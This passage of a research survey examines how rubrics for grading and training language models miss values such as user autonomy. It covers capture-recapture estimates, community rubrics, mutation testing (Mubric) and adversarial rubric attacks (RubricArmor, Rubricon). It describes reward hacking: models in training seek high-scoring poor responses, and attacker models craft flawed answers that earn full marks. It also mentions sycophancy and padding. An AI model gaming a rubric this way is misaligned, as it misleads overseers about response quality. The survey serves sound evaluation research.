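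These shares don't show that justice is neglected in the data. Perhaps few of the users' questions involved justice, and the researchers did not count the entries in which it mattered, so the audit provides no omission rate. They also labelled both the chosen and rejected responses, so the percentages describe what the conversations are about and reveal little about which values people favoured when choosing. Each entry got only one label, so a response that served two values counted toward only one of them.

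#### Who writes the list of values

Obi and colleagues' list has seven headings, and none of them is autonomy. An audit that reported results only under these headings would still not show that autonomy was missing, because it could detect only missing criteria that the list's writers had included.

A heading as broad as "well-being" will rarely reveal a gap, because almost any criterion in a medical rubric could count toward it. A narrower heading, such as "lets the patient choose between treatments", is more likely to reveal one. But narrow headings make the list longer, and the auditor has to check every criterion against every heading.

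An auditor can reduce this dependence by using lists from several sources, such as the 158 values that ABench derived for Chinese culture. A developer's own principles are another source. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, based its test questions on 12 principles from the company's Model Spec, including "Be empathetic" and "Avoid overstepping". Such a list covers only what the developer has thought of, but the developer can hardly dismiss its own principles as irrelevant.

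### Estimating how many criteria nobody listed

When people write criteria independently, the overlap between their lists can show roughly how many criteria they all missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks and releases them, and later counts how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one author lists 12 criteria for a task and another lists 10, with 6 on both lists. The first author found 6 of the second author's 10 criteria, or 60%. If the first author also found 60% of all the criteria that matter, then 12 is 60% of the total:

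estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different criteria, so about 4 are missing from both. The developer can't identify those 4 with this method, but can see that the search is unfinished. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. An overlap of 5 would have given a total of 24, and an overlap of 7 a total of about 17.

The formula assumes that all criteria are equally easy to think of and that one author's omissions are unrelated to the other's. In practice, authors tend to remember the same obvious criteria and forget the same subtle ones. Suppose 30 criteria matter, and each author has a 90% chance of listing each of 10 obvious ones but only a 15% chance of listing each of 20 subtle ones. On average, each author would list 9 + 3 = 12 criteria, and about 8.6 would appear on both lists. The formula would estimate a total of about 17,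 and the two lists together would already contain about 15. The developer would conclude that one or two criteria were missing, when about 15 were.

Errors in matching can push the estimate the other way. An auditor who mistakes two wordings of the same criterion for different criteria will undercount the overlap and overestimate the total.

#### Experience from software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors check the same program or document for faults, and a manager uses the overlap between their findings to help decide whether to order another inspection.

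Capture-recapture estimates tend to be too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and proposes a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

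*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) explains that some versions allow for faults that are harder to find than others. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most evaluations recommend one of these versions, Mh-JK. It uses the number of faults that only one inspector found, because a large number suggests that many others remain. In its simplest form, with four inspectors, it adds three-quarters of that number to the total found. If four rubric authors listed 22 different criteria, 8 of which appeared on only one list, the estimated total would be 22 + 0.75 × 8 = 28.

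#### A rough test on rubrics

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for rubrics. RubricBench produced suitable lists, because two annotators wrote criteria for every task before a reviewer merged them. The overlap between those lists would give an estimate for the whole benchmark. Averaging over 1,147 tasks would remove much of the random error, but not the error from both annotators tending to miss the same criteria.

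Karkehabadi and colleagues provide figures for a rough test in which the true total is known. On two of their tasks, their system found 89.5% of the experts' criteria, and a single request to the same language model found 82.9%. Together they found 93.4%, whereas they would have found about 98% if they had missed criteria independently.

For every 100 expert criteria, the two lists contained 89.5 and 82.9, with 79.0 in common, so together they covered 93.4. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 89.5 × 82.9 ÷ 79.0, or about 93.9. That implies about 0.5 criteria were missing from both lists, when 6.6 were. Two tasks are very little evidence, but the formula underestimated the number missing, as expected, and by a large margin.

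Asking one model to play several people is unlikely to solve this problem. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a language model writes criteria in turn as various experts, including a linguist and an AI researcher, and then merges the lists. The linguist's instructions mention tone and conciseness, so this role could well add criteria that other rubric writers forget. But the same model plays every role, so overlap between the lists is poor evidence that few criteria are missing.

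### Criteria written by the public and by affected groups

People with different backgrounds are less likely to forget the same things. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK and 17 people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants discussed how AI-generated images should show objects from their own lives, such as a guide cane, a drum or a racing boat. The researchers turned these comments into rubrics and compared them with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote for the same objects.

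Most of GPT-4o's rubrics omitted a feature that the participants considered essential, or described it too vaguely. The rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. This gap would have mattered, because four of the five image generators tested got the membrane wrong in every mridangam image. For an electronic braille notetaker, GPT-4o required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person. However, its rubric for the Kasavu saree largely matched the community's.

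The groups were small, GPT-4o is an old model, and the study doesn't report how many criteria were missing. Its results still suggest where to look for omissions, since the model did worst on an object that few sighted people have used.

The researchers also left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed about. For example, participants disagreed about whether a cane with red reflective tape was a fair representation, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this choice reflects a value judgment. A consensus rule can remove a minority's criterion even when every author belongs to the affected group.

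In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public also helped write the principles used to train a language model. OpenAI later compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes they suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

CoVal applied this approach to rubrics. Hitzig and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 questions on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers per question. Participants ranked the answers, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria.

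Some participants asked for what the job-offer rubric lacks. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the response should give arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion. One example can't show how often the public would add criteria like this, but the dataset is published, so an auditor could count them.

Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of the rubrics. The full version has about 15 criteria per question, including ones that conflict. The core version usually has four, chosen because they were rated highly and are compatible, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In one question, a manager wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. The full rubric has a criterion for a clear moral objection to discrimination and another for a neutral tone that doesn't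 scold the user. The core rubric has neither, so someone who read only that version would not learn that people had disagreed about this.

The scoring in the full version also gives more weight to common ideas. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it, so it is on the list but gets half the weight of a ready-made one that 16 people rated equally highly.

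Dropping most of the criteria made little difference to the rankings. In a follow-up study on 140 of the questions, the long and short versions put pairs of answers in the same order about 90% of the time, and each agreed with the crowd's overall ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. This is weak evidence that the dropped criteria were unimportant. The three answers to each question were the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it, so they may seldom have differed on something that only a few people wanted. The crowd's ranking was also an average, so the preferences of a small minority would hardly affect it.

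## Finding gaps by testing a rubric on responses

Comparing responses can reveal a missing criterion that nobody has written down, which an auditor couldn't find by checking another list. If two responses get the same score but one is better, the rubric may lack a criterion for whatever makes the difference. For example, responses A and C both get full marks under the original job-offer rubric. Someone who reads them side by side may notice that only C leaves the choice to the user, even if they would never have thought of this while reading the rubric.

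Scores can also be equal because the judge made a mistake, a vague criterion left a fault unpenalized, or a response lost points on one criterion but made them up on another. The auditor should therefore compare the verdicts on each criterion as well as the totals. It is harder to obtain responses that differ in a way the rubric ignores.

### Comparing different attempts at a task

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft paper, give an invented example. A user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric checks that the column exists, that each total is correct and that no other sheet has changed. Three AI systems attempt the task:

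- One writes a formula that adds up each row.
- One works out the same numbers and pastes them in as fixed values.
- One writes the formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet.

Only the formulas will update if the user later corrects a monthly figure, but they get the same score as the pasted values because no criterion covers this difference. The restyled heading reveals a different fault. One criterion is vague, so judges may disagree about whether restyling counts as a change.

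RubricCraft automates this comparison. AI agents attempt the task under different settings, such as the model and the amount of reasoning, and a judge gives a verdict with evidence on every criterion for each attempt. A separate agent looks for differences between the attempts that no criterion covers, and another turns them into new criteria. The attempts need to vary in quality, because uniformly good or bad ones get nearly identical verdicts.

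Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft's rubrics on 259 business spreadsheet tasks, each with outputs from three models. They called an output wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched the benchmark's reference workbook. The judge passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs when it used RubricCraft's rubrics, and 42.6% when it used rubrics that the same model had written from only the task and the source workbook. With RubricCraft's rubrics, the judge also failed none of the 190 outputs that passed the benchmark's own check, so these rubrics were not simply stricter.

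However, these figures provide little evidence about the value of comparing attempts, because the rubrics drew on only one attempt per task and the model that wrote them also had a detailed prompt and a list of differences between the source and reference workbooks. When Hasanbeig and colleagues graded one model's outputs three times with several sets of rubrics, most of the improvement was already there before any repair.

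| Rubrics | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Written from the task and source workbook alone | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first drafts | 32.7% |
| Drafts repaired using one attempt | 32.1% |
| Drafts repaired using attempts from three models | 40.6% |

The attempts from three models led to 29 repairs, 20 of them to rubrics that had passed the test with a single attempt. AI reviewers audited 19 of those 20 and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 to be regressions and 4 to be neutral. On 27 tasks, the repaired rubrics covered 48.6% of the fixes that the benchmark required, up from 38.5%.

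Yet the same rubrics passed more outputs that were counted as wrong than the first drafts did. This was partly because the reference workbook was itself wrong on 11 of the 19 audited tasks, so some of those outputs were right. But some of the repairs were bad, including one kind that made rubrics accept a mistake all three models had made. The audit is therefore modest evidence that varied attempts expose real gaps, but it also shows that not every repair based on them should be adopted.

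Testing could also miss an omitted value if the responses all handle the question the same way. When users asked models to make a major life decision in HumanAgencyBench, the typical response ended with a recommendation. If only 5% of responses to the job-offer question left the decision to the user, a sample of three independent responses would include at least one of these about 14% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 64% of the time. An auditor could get more variety by changing the instructions, for example by asking some models for a straight answer and others for help thinking the question through.

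### Damaging a good response on purpose

An auditor can create a revealing difference instead of waiting for one. Software engineers do this in mutation testing by inserting faults into a working program and checking whether its tests catch them. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to rubrics.

The first step was to build a catalogue of defects. A language model was given 1,000 pairs of responses, along with which one in each pair was preferred, and identified what was wrong with the other. It then grouped similar defects across subjects, so that misusing a concept in mathematics and misusing one in programming, for example, became a single kind. The catalogue has 201 kinds of defect, each with a condition for when it applies and an instruction for introducing it into a response.

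To test a rubric for a new task, Mubric works as follows:

1. One model drafts a rubric from the task, and another writes a good response.
2. A model picks the kinds of defect that apply and introduces each into its own copy of the response.
3. A checking model discards any copy in which the defect is missing or does not make the response worse.
4. The judge scores the original and the damaged copies, giving each criterion 0 to 4 points. Software converts the weighted total to a scale of 0 to 100.
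5. A model revises the rubric to catch the defects it missed. Mubric keeps the revision only if it does better on the same copies.

A rubric counts as having caught a defect if

fall in total score ≥ 8, or fall on any one criterion ≥ 2

If neither happens, the judge scores the case three more times and the majority result stands. The rule for single criteria matters in a long rubric. If a criterion has 5% of the weight, a drop of 2 points out of 4 lowers the total by only 2.5 points, but the defect still counts as caught. Mubric therefore tests for values that the rubric misses entirely, so a value with an explicit low weight would pass.

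In one example, a user asks for a tahini recipe. The damaged copy falsely claims that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil. The draft rubric checked the ingredients and the steps and gave both versions 100. After the revision added a criterion against false claims, the damaged copy scored 87.5.

A judge can miss a defect even when the rubric has a criterion for it. In another example, the damaged copy multiplied 130 by 60 and got 78,000 instead of 7,800. The rubric already required correct arithmetic, but the judge gave full marks. Making the criterion more explicit by mentioning the intermediate steps solved the problem.

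Yang and colleagues tested Mubric on 703 tasks with two judges, counting how often its rubrics gave the higher score to the response that people or the benchmark preferred. They did so 57.27% of the time, 7.48 percentage points more than the best of six competing methods. About three-fifths of that lead came from the 129 chat questions in the RM-Bench benchmark, although Mubric had the best result in eight of the ten combinations of dataset and judge.

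A comparison with simpler versions, using the cheaper judge, gives a better idea of what the damaged responses contribute.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Draft rubric, no revision | 47.94% |
| Revision without any test on responses | 45.38% |
| Test with defects invented for each task | 44.24% |
| Full Mubric | 51.78% |

Asking a model to improve the rubric without evidence made it slightly worse. Testing the rubric on damaged responses helped only when the defects came from the catalogue, which suggests that the choice of defects matters as much as the procedure.

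#### Standards that the task does not state

Yang and colleagues left safety tasks out of the evaluation because safety may depend on outside policies that the task does not mention. Autonomy poses the same problem because the job-offer question does not specify who should make the decision. If a damaged copy of response B told the user to take the job, the checking model might rate the copy as more helpful and discard it before the rubric was tested on it. The 57.27% therefore does not measure how well Mubric would find a missing autonomy criterion.

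The catalogue also covers some aspects of quality more thoroughly than others. Of its 201 kinds of defect, 43 concern logical correctness and 5 concern conciseness. It sorts defects by 12 aspects, such as factuality, completeness and readability, but autonomy is not one of them. Eleven kinds change the stance of a response, and some of these might involve pressing a choice on the user, but an auditor who cares about autonomy can't rely on that.

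An auditor could partly fix both problems by adding defects that violate the developer's own principles and giving those principles to the checking model along with the task. For example, "Avoid overstepping", one of the principles OpenAI used in CoVal, would give the model a reason to keep the damaged copy.

### Full marks for a poor response

A model in training searches, in effect, for responses that score well, whether or not they are good. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, carry out this search before training starts. (They are a different group from the one behind Mubric.) Their method, RubricArmor, has four steps:

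1. An attacker model reads the task and the rubric, writes a seriously flawed response that should still get full marks, and names the flaw.
2. The judge grades the response. The attack goes ahead only if every criterion is met.
3. A quality judge decides whether the flaw is real and does substantial harm. It receives the task, the response and the attacker's description of the flaw, but not the rubric.
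4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the response now fails a criterion and a reviewing model approves the changes.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one case, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris. The attacker's answer named Paris but placed it in Asia, and it got full marks.

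On nine sets of response pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better response higher 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 70.11% for the drafts and 73.97% for the strongest rival. Most of the benefit came from having the attacker write a real response with a deliberate, confirmed flaw. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible flaws without writing a response. It was 72.80% when the attacker wrote responses that met the rubric but did not try to make them bad, and nobody confirmed a flaw.

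The rubrics grew little, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark, so many of the repairs must have reworded or replaced existing criteria.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also improved communication, which training on rubrics can neglect. On difficult HealthBench conversations, which were not part of the training, Qwen2.5-7B's communication score rose from 52.7 to 56.3 with RubricArmor's rubrics and fell to 51.2 with the strongest rival's.

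The attacker could easily write response A for the job-offer rubric, since A already gets full marks. But the quality judge is instructed not to impose requirements that the task does not support, so it could reasonably find A adequate because the user asked whether to take the job and got an answer. This rule keeps the repair model from filling rubrics with arbitrary demands, but it also makes the model unlikely to add a criterion for an unstated value.

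#### A reviewer who has not seen the list

RubricArmor's quality judge only confirms or rejects the flaw that the attacker names. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Handshake AI, instead asks a reviewer to list whatever is wrong with a response. The reviewer sees the request but not the rubric.

Rubricon uses this reviewer twice. First, a model writes deliberately weak responses that the rubric may fail to penalize, and the reviewer lists their defects. Then a model writes a response intended to meet every criterion, and the reviewer lists what a good answer would still need. Another call to the model writes a criterion for any relevant point that the rubric does not cover. Because the reviewer never sees the rubric, it cannot mistake it for a complete list, as the students did with the shortened fault trees.

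Tkachenko and colleagues measured the effect of each stage. They used expert rubrics and Rubricon's rubrics to rank eight models' responses to the same task, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table gives the average over four benchmarks.

| Stage | Agreement with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
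| Add missing criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Add explicit requirements of the request | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Review deliberately weak responses | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Review responses written to meet the rubric | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Reviewing responses made a difference on average, but borrowing from the other drafts and rereading the request did not. This fits the earlier finding that asking one model for more criteria in the same way soon stops helping. A second round raised agreement to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. A model trained on Rubricon's rubrics also scored higher on 500 unseen HealthBench conversations, at 0.739 against 0.708 for the same model trained on the competing method's rubrics.

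Agreement with experts has the same weakness here as in rubric recall, because a criterion that the experts also forgot earns no credit. Rubricon's final stage could even remove such a criterion, since it drops any that a weaker model meets more often than a stronger one by more than 10 percentage points. This makes sense for accuracy, but the stronger model is not always better at respecting users. In HumanAgencyBench, Anthropic's Claude 4 models did far worse than its Claude 3.5 models at maintaining social boundaries. If a weaker model left the decision to the user in 60% of its responses and a stronger one did so in 40%, Rubricon would delete "Leaves the decision to the user".

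Rubricon also removes criteria that a weak or evasive response could satisfy. In one example, someone asks what to do about a friend who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. The final stage removed several criteria against dangerous advice, such as reassuring the user that they could manage the situation at home. Agreement between the rubric's ranking of the eight responses and the physicians' ranking then rose from 0.420 to 0.925. Most of those responses presumably avoided the dangerous advice anyway, so the criteria did little to separate them. A model in training might give such advice, and it would lose fewer points for doing so without the criteria.

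### Explaining disagreements with rubric-free judgments

Mahmoud and colleagues found 304 pairs of responses on which a panel reversed its verdict when it judged without the rubric. They wanted to measure the effect of training, but an auditor could use pairs like these to look for gaps in the rubric. If the responses that win without the rubric share a feature, the rubric may lack a criterion for it.

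An auditor who suspects that a rubric misses a feature judges care about can test this by counting preferences. Suppose the auditor collects 80 pairs in which both responses get the same rubric score but only one leaves the decision to the user. If the feature made no difference, judges working without the rubric would prefer that response about 40 times, and the count would rarely exceed 49 by chance. A count of 60 would mean that the judges care about the feature or about something that goes with it, perhaps brevity or kindness.

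When the auditor has no feature in mind, a language model can propose some. Mubric's catalogue began this way, with a model explaining people's preferences between responses. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* cites another example from 2025, in which Findeis and colleagues condensed preference data into a short list of written principles and tested whether they could reproduce the original choices. An auditor could check such a list for principles that match no criterion in the rubric. A model can always invent a plausible reason why one response won, so a principle is more convincing if it also predicts choices the model did not see when proposing it.

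A feature that predicts preferences may still not deserve any points. Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so a criterion derived from their choices might have rewarded flattery. The gaps an auditor finds also depend on who judges the responses. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric reached opposite conclusions about the science answers, so an auditor who used only one of them might look for a gap in the wrong place or miss it.

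#### Learning from experts' comments

An expert's margin comments are more informative than a preference between two responses because they show what bothered the expert and where. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, a language model drafts a rubric from such comments and then uses it to predict what the expert wrote about particular passages. When a prediction misses the expert's point, the model revises the rubric, for example by adding a missing criterion or narrowing one that applied too widely.

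For reviews of research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. The first version included missing citations and vague research questions. The second added unclear wording, material in the wrong section, and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. It also credited things the reviewer had praised, such as a well-written account of a study's limitations.

The predictions became more accurate too. Across nine kinds of document, their average score was 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one. But only the research proposals and a set of student essays had naturally occurring comments. The revised rubrics raised the scores from 3.00 to 3.42 for the proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for the essays. For the other seven kinds, a language model had written the comments from existing rubrics, so those tests show that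 the method can recover known criteria but could not have revealed any that the existing rubrics lacked.

The comments on research proposals also came from a single reviewer, so the rubric reflects what one person tends to mention. Experts may not comment on something they take for granted or rarely think about. A careers adviser who marked up response A might correct its tax advice but not object that it makes the decision for the user.

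### An autonomy test for the job-offer rubric

A controlled rewrite gives the clearest evidence of whether a rubric omits autonomy. An auditor takes a response that respects the user's choice and rewrites only the relevant part so that it no longer does, keeping the facts, length and tone as similar as possible. If the score doesn't fall, the rubric gives autonomy no weight.

Suppose response B ends with "Only you can decide how to weigh these things." An auditor could replace that sentence with an order or a heavy hint, and make a similar change to response C. The table shows the scores before and after each change, assuming the judge applies every criterion correctly. The last column shows the scores when "Leaves the decision to the user" is added to the rubric for 3 points.

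| Response | New ending | Original rubric | With the fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | "You have to take this job." | 0.80 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.77 |
| B | "Few people in your position would turn this down." | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.85 or 0.62 |
| C | "Take the job, or you will regret it." | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.77 |

The order raises B's score under the original rubric because it counts as a clear recommendation. But this rewrite changes two things at once, since B now recommends an option and also presses the user to take it. The hint presses the user without clearly recommending anything, and B's score stays the same. C's score also stays the same, because C already made a recommendation. Together the three rewrites show that the original rubric gives no points for leaving the choice to the user but does give points for an order that takes the choice away.

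The hint also exposes a weakness in the fourth criterion. One judge might decide that the user still has the final say and give B its 3 points, while another might see the hint as pressure and withhold them. An auditor who tested only the order would have thought the new criterion worked.

The auditor needs to grade each version several times, because verdicts on the same text vary, and to ask people who haven't seen the rubric which version they prefer. If they are evenly divided, the auditor has found a difference that the rubric doesn't measure, but hasn't shown that the rubric should reward either version.

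One question is not enough to judge a whole set of rubrics. The average change in score across 50 questions about personal decisions estimates the effective weight of autonomy for responses of this kind. If pressing a choice on the user raised the score by 0.20 on 20 questions and made no difference on the other 30, the average rise would be 0.08, so leaving the decision to the user would have an effective weight of −0.08. The auditor could base more rewrites on the faults that HumanAgencyBench deducts points for, or on other values on their list.

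### Values that no response brings to light

The rewrite test works only for a value that someone has already named. The other methods can reveal a value nobody had in mind, but only if it makes a visible difference somewhere and a reviewer objects. For example, a missing autonomy criterion would go unnoticed if every attempt gave the user an order, the catalogue didn't list this as a defect, and the reviewers liked firm advice.

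These failures are likely to occur together when one model does every step. In RubricArmor, the same model writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the flaws and repairs them. If that model does not count making decisions for people as a flaw, more rounds will not help. Human reviewers, especially the kind of people who ask such questions, would probably help more than another copy of the model.

An auditor can measure how serious this blind spot is. Some of the public's rubrics in CoVal include criteria favoring responses that let users reach their own conclusions. The auditor could delete those criteria, along with some about facts for comparison, then run each method on what remains and count how often it restores each kind. A method that restored 70% of the deleted criteria about facts but only 10% of those about autonomy would be a poor way to check whether a rubric neglects autonomy.

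Missing criteria about long-term effects are the hardest to find this way, because a response that causes harm later may look no different from one that doesn't. An auditor can rewrite a response to include a suspected cause of later harm, such as an invitation to bring every future decision to the chatbot, but this only tests causes that someone already suspects.

A trial that followed users could find such a gap, but it would need many people and a long time. If 20% of people regretted their decision after one kind of answer and 30% after another, a randomised trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the trial measured regret after a year, it would cover only one type of question, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

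## Ways to repair a gap and what they cost

After an auditor finds a missing value, the developer can change the rubric or leave the gap and disclose it. The table compares five options, assuming the rubric is public.

| Repair | Does the value now affect the score? | Can an outsider see how much? | Likely new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a criterion | Yes | Yes, from its points | Other criteria lose weight, or one quality counts twice |
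| Add a general criterion, or use one overall score | If the judge thinks of it | Only by testing the judge | The weight changes with the judge |
| Give more weight to criteria against errors and padding | Only if one of them covers it | Yes, from the points | Useful content may count as padding |
| Add criteria during training | If a model notices it and approves | Only from a log of the new criteria | A model's preferences become part of the reward |
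| List the value with zero points and a reason | No | Yes, it is zero | The list may look more complete than it is |

### Adding a criterion

Suppose the author adds "Leaves the decision to the user" to the job-offer rubric for 3 points. The total rises from 10 to 13, so the weight of each 4-point criterion falls from 40% to 31%, and the weight of the clear recommendation falls from 20% to 15%. A response that ignores the mother's care now loses 0.31 instead of 0.40.

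This dilution is correct if the new criterion deserves its 3 points, because the gap had inflated the other weights. But the dilution grows with each repair. With five new 3-point criteria, the total would be 25, and a response that ignored the mother's care would lose only 0.16. The author could write some of the new criteria as penalties, which don't change the denominator, or raise the points for the most important criteria.

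New criteria can also overlap. If one auditor adds "Leaves the decision to the user" and another adds "Does not pressure the user", each worth 3 points, response B earns 6 points for what is largely one quality, and its lead over A grows from 0.08 to 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a model to merge several rubrics for the same question and remove duplicate checks. However, the model must also drop any item that most of the rubrics lack, so it would remove a criterion that fills a gap but appears in only one rubric.

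The rubric's author also has to choose a weight. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang and colleagues have a model compare each pair of criteria in both orders, and one criterion counts as more important only if it wins both times. Suppose a winning criterion gets twice the weight of a losing one. If money, care and leaving the decision to the user tie but all beat the clear recommendation, the weights are 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and B outscores A by 6/7 to 5/7. If the comparisons contradict one another, the model reconsiders them, and software then calculates a compromise.

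On six benchmarks, using these weights instead of equal weights raised accuracy in picking the better response by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. Another method, which lowers the weight of correlated criteria, raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points, so double counting probably causes some of the errors under equal weights.

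Long rubrics require many more comparisons. A rubric with four criteria needs 12 and one with 26 needs 650. At 650 per rubric, a collection the size of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training set would need about 8 million. With this method, a model also determines whether autonomy matters more than a clear recommendation.

A developer could instead ask users to choose between responses and infer the weights from their choices, as Pan and colleagues do. Each choice rules out some weights. For example, if the other points are fixed, someone who prefers B to A must give the new criterion more than 2 points. If no weights fit all of a person's choices, a weighted sum doesn't describe that person's preferences.

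A well-weighted criterion does little good if the judge applies it badly. If the judge gives the right verdict on the new criterion with probability q for each response, B scores higher than A on average only if 3(2q − 1) > 2, so q must be above about 83%.

Subjective criteria may not reach that standard. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five candidate judges with the majority verdicts of three frontier models on 40 medical responses. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.85 when the judges chose the better of two responses overall, but only 0.35 to 0.58 when they decided whether each part of a response was necessary.

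### General criteria and overall scores

A general criterion such as "Serves the user's interests" could cover autonomy as well as values nobody has thought of. Suppose it is worth 3 points, which B always earns and A loses only when the judge thinks of autonomy. If A leads by 2 points on the other criteria, B scores higher on average only if the judge thinks of autonomy more than two-thirds of the time.

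In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a reward based on four general criteria: correctness, completeness, conciseness and practical help. It worked less well than criteria written for each prompt. They attribute this to the general criteria missing each prompt's particular requirements and common mistakes.

Ryu and colleagues kept the specific criteria and added two general ones, requiring every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts and tested several other repairs the same way. The table's win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model to the original.

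| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Win rate | Average length in characters | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| Overall comparison with the original model | 27.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
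| Criteria added during training | 38.7 | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5 | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

The general criteria made little difference on the medical test prompts and a somewhat larger difference on HealthBench. GPT-5.4 had the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges, which favour a short, accurate answer over a long one with mistakes. The win rates may therefore exaggerate the benefit of repairs that shorten responses.

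For the overall comparison, a judge weighed rubric coverage, necessity and correctness together and rewarded a response if it was better than the original model's. The model trained this way won far more often than the one trained on the standard score, but its rubric score rose by only 4.9 points, compared with 13.1 under standard training.

A developer can also have the judge read the rubric and give one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues compared an overall score from 1 to 10 with a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the criteria. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. The overall score gave the strongest results.

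Their best-known figure, a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, does not measure the difference between these two methods. It compares training on an overall score given with the rubric to training on one given without it. HealthBench also scores responses with its own rubrics, so the improvement can't show whether values missing from rubrics fared any better.

The judge's instructions were to rate each response by how well it satisfied the rubric. A judge that followed them strictly would give response C no credit for leaving the choice to the user. For omitted values to count, the developer would have to tell the judge to consider qualities outside the rubric.

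*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that an overall score did better than a sum in its medical experiment. The advantage held for a larger model and in dialogue, but in science an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss. Even in medicine, some of the benefit may have come from no longer rewarding each easy criterion separately, rather than from counting anything the list omitted.

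With an overall score, a value omitted from the rubric can affect the result again, but nobody can see how much weight it gets. The judge may also make trade-offs without explaining them, which Pan and colleagues call silent value completion. An outsider could estimate the weight by rewriting responses and rescoring them, but would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the judge.

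### More weight for criteria against errors and padding

Raising existing weights can't restore a value that has no criterion, because any multiple of zero is still zero. It can help only if an absence-based criterion already covers the value.

Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria in the medical rubrics. The win rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test prompts but fell slightly on HealthBench, and responses were almost as long as before. Even a large increase would leave these criteria with a minority of the total weight because they began with so little. If they held 8.6% of the weight, as Mahmoud and colleagues found, tripling their points would give them about 22%. The criteria also cover only the faults their author listed.

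Some penalties may even encourage padding. Gunjal and colleagues told the model writing their medical rubrics to begin each pitfall with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A penalty for not mentioning something gives a model another reason to add content, so increasing its weight would encourage more padding. In one of their tests, removing the pitfalls did not change the trained model's HealthBench score (37.2%). They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it has to anticipate another model's typical mistakes.

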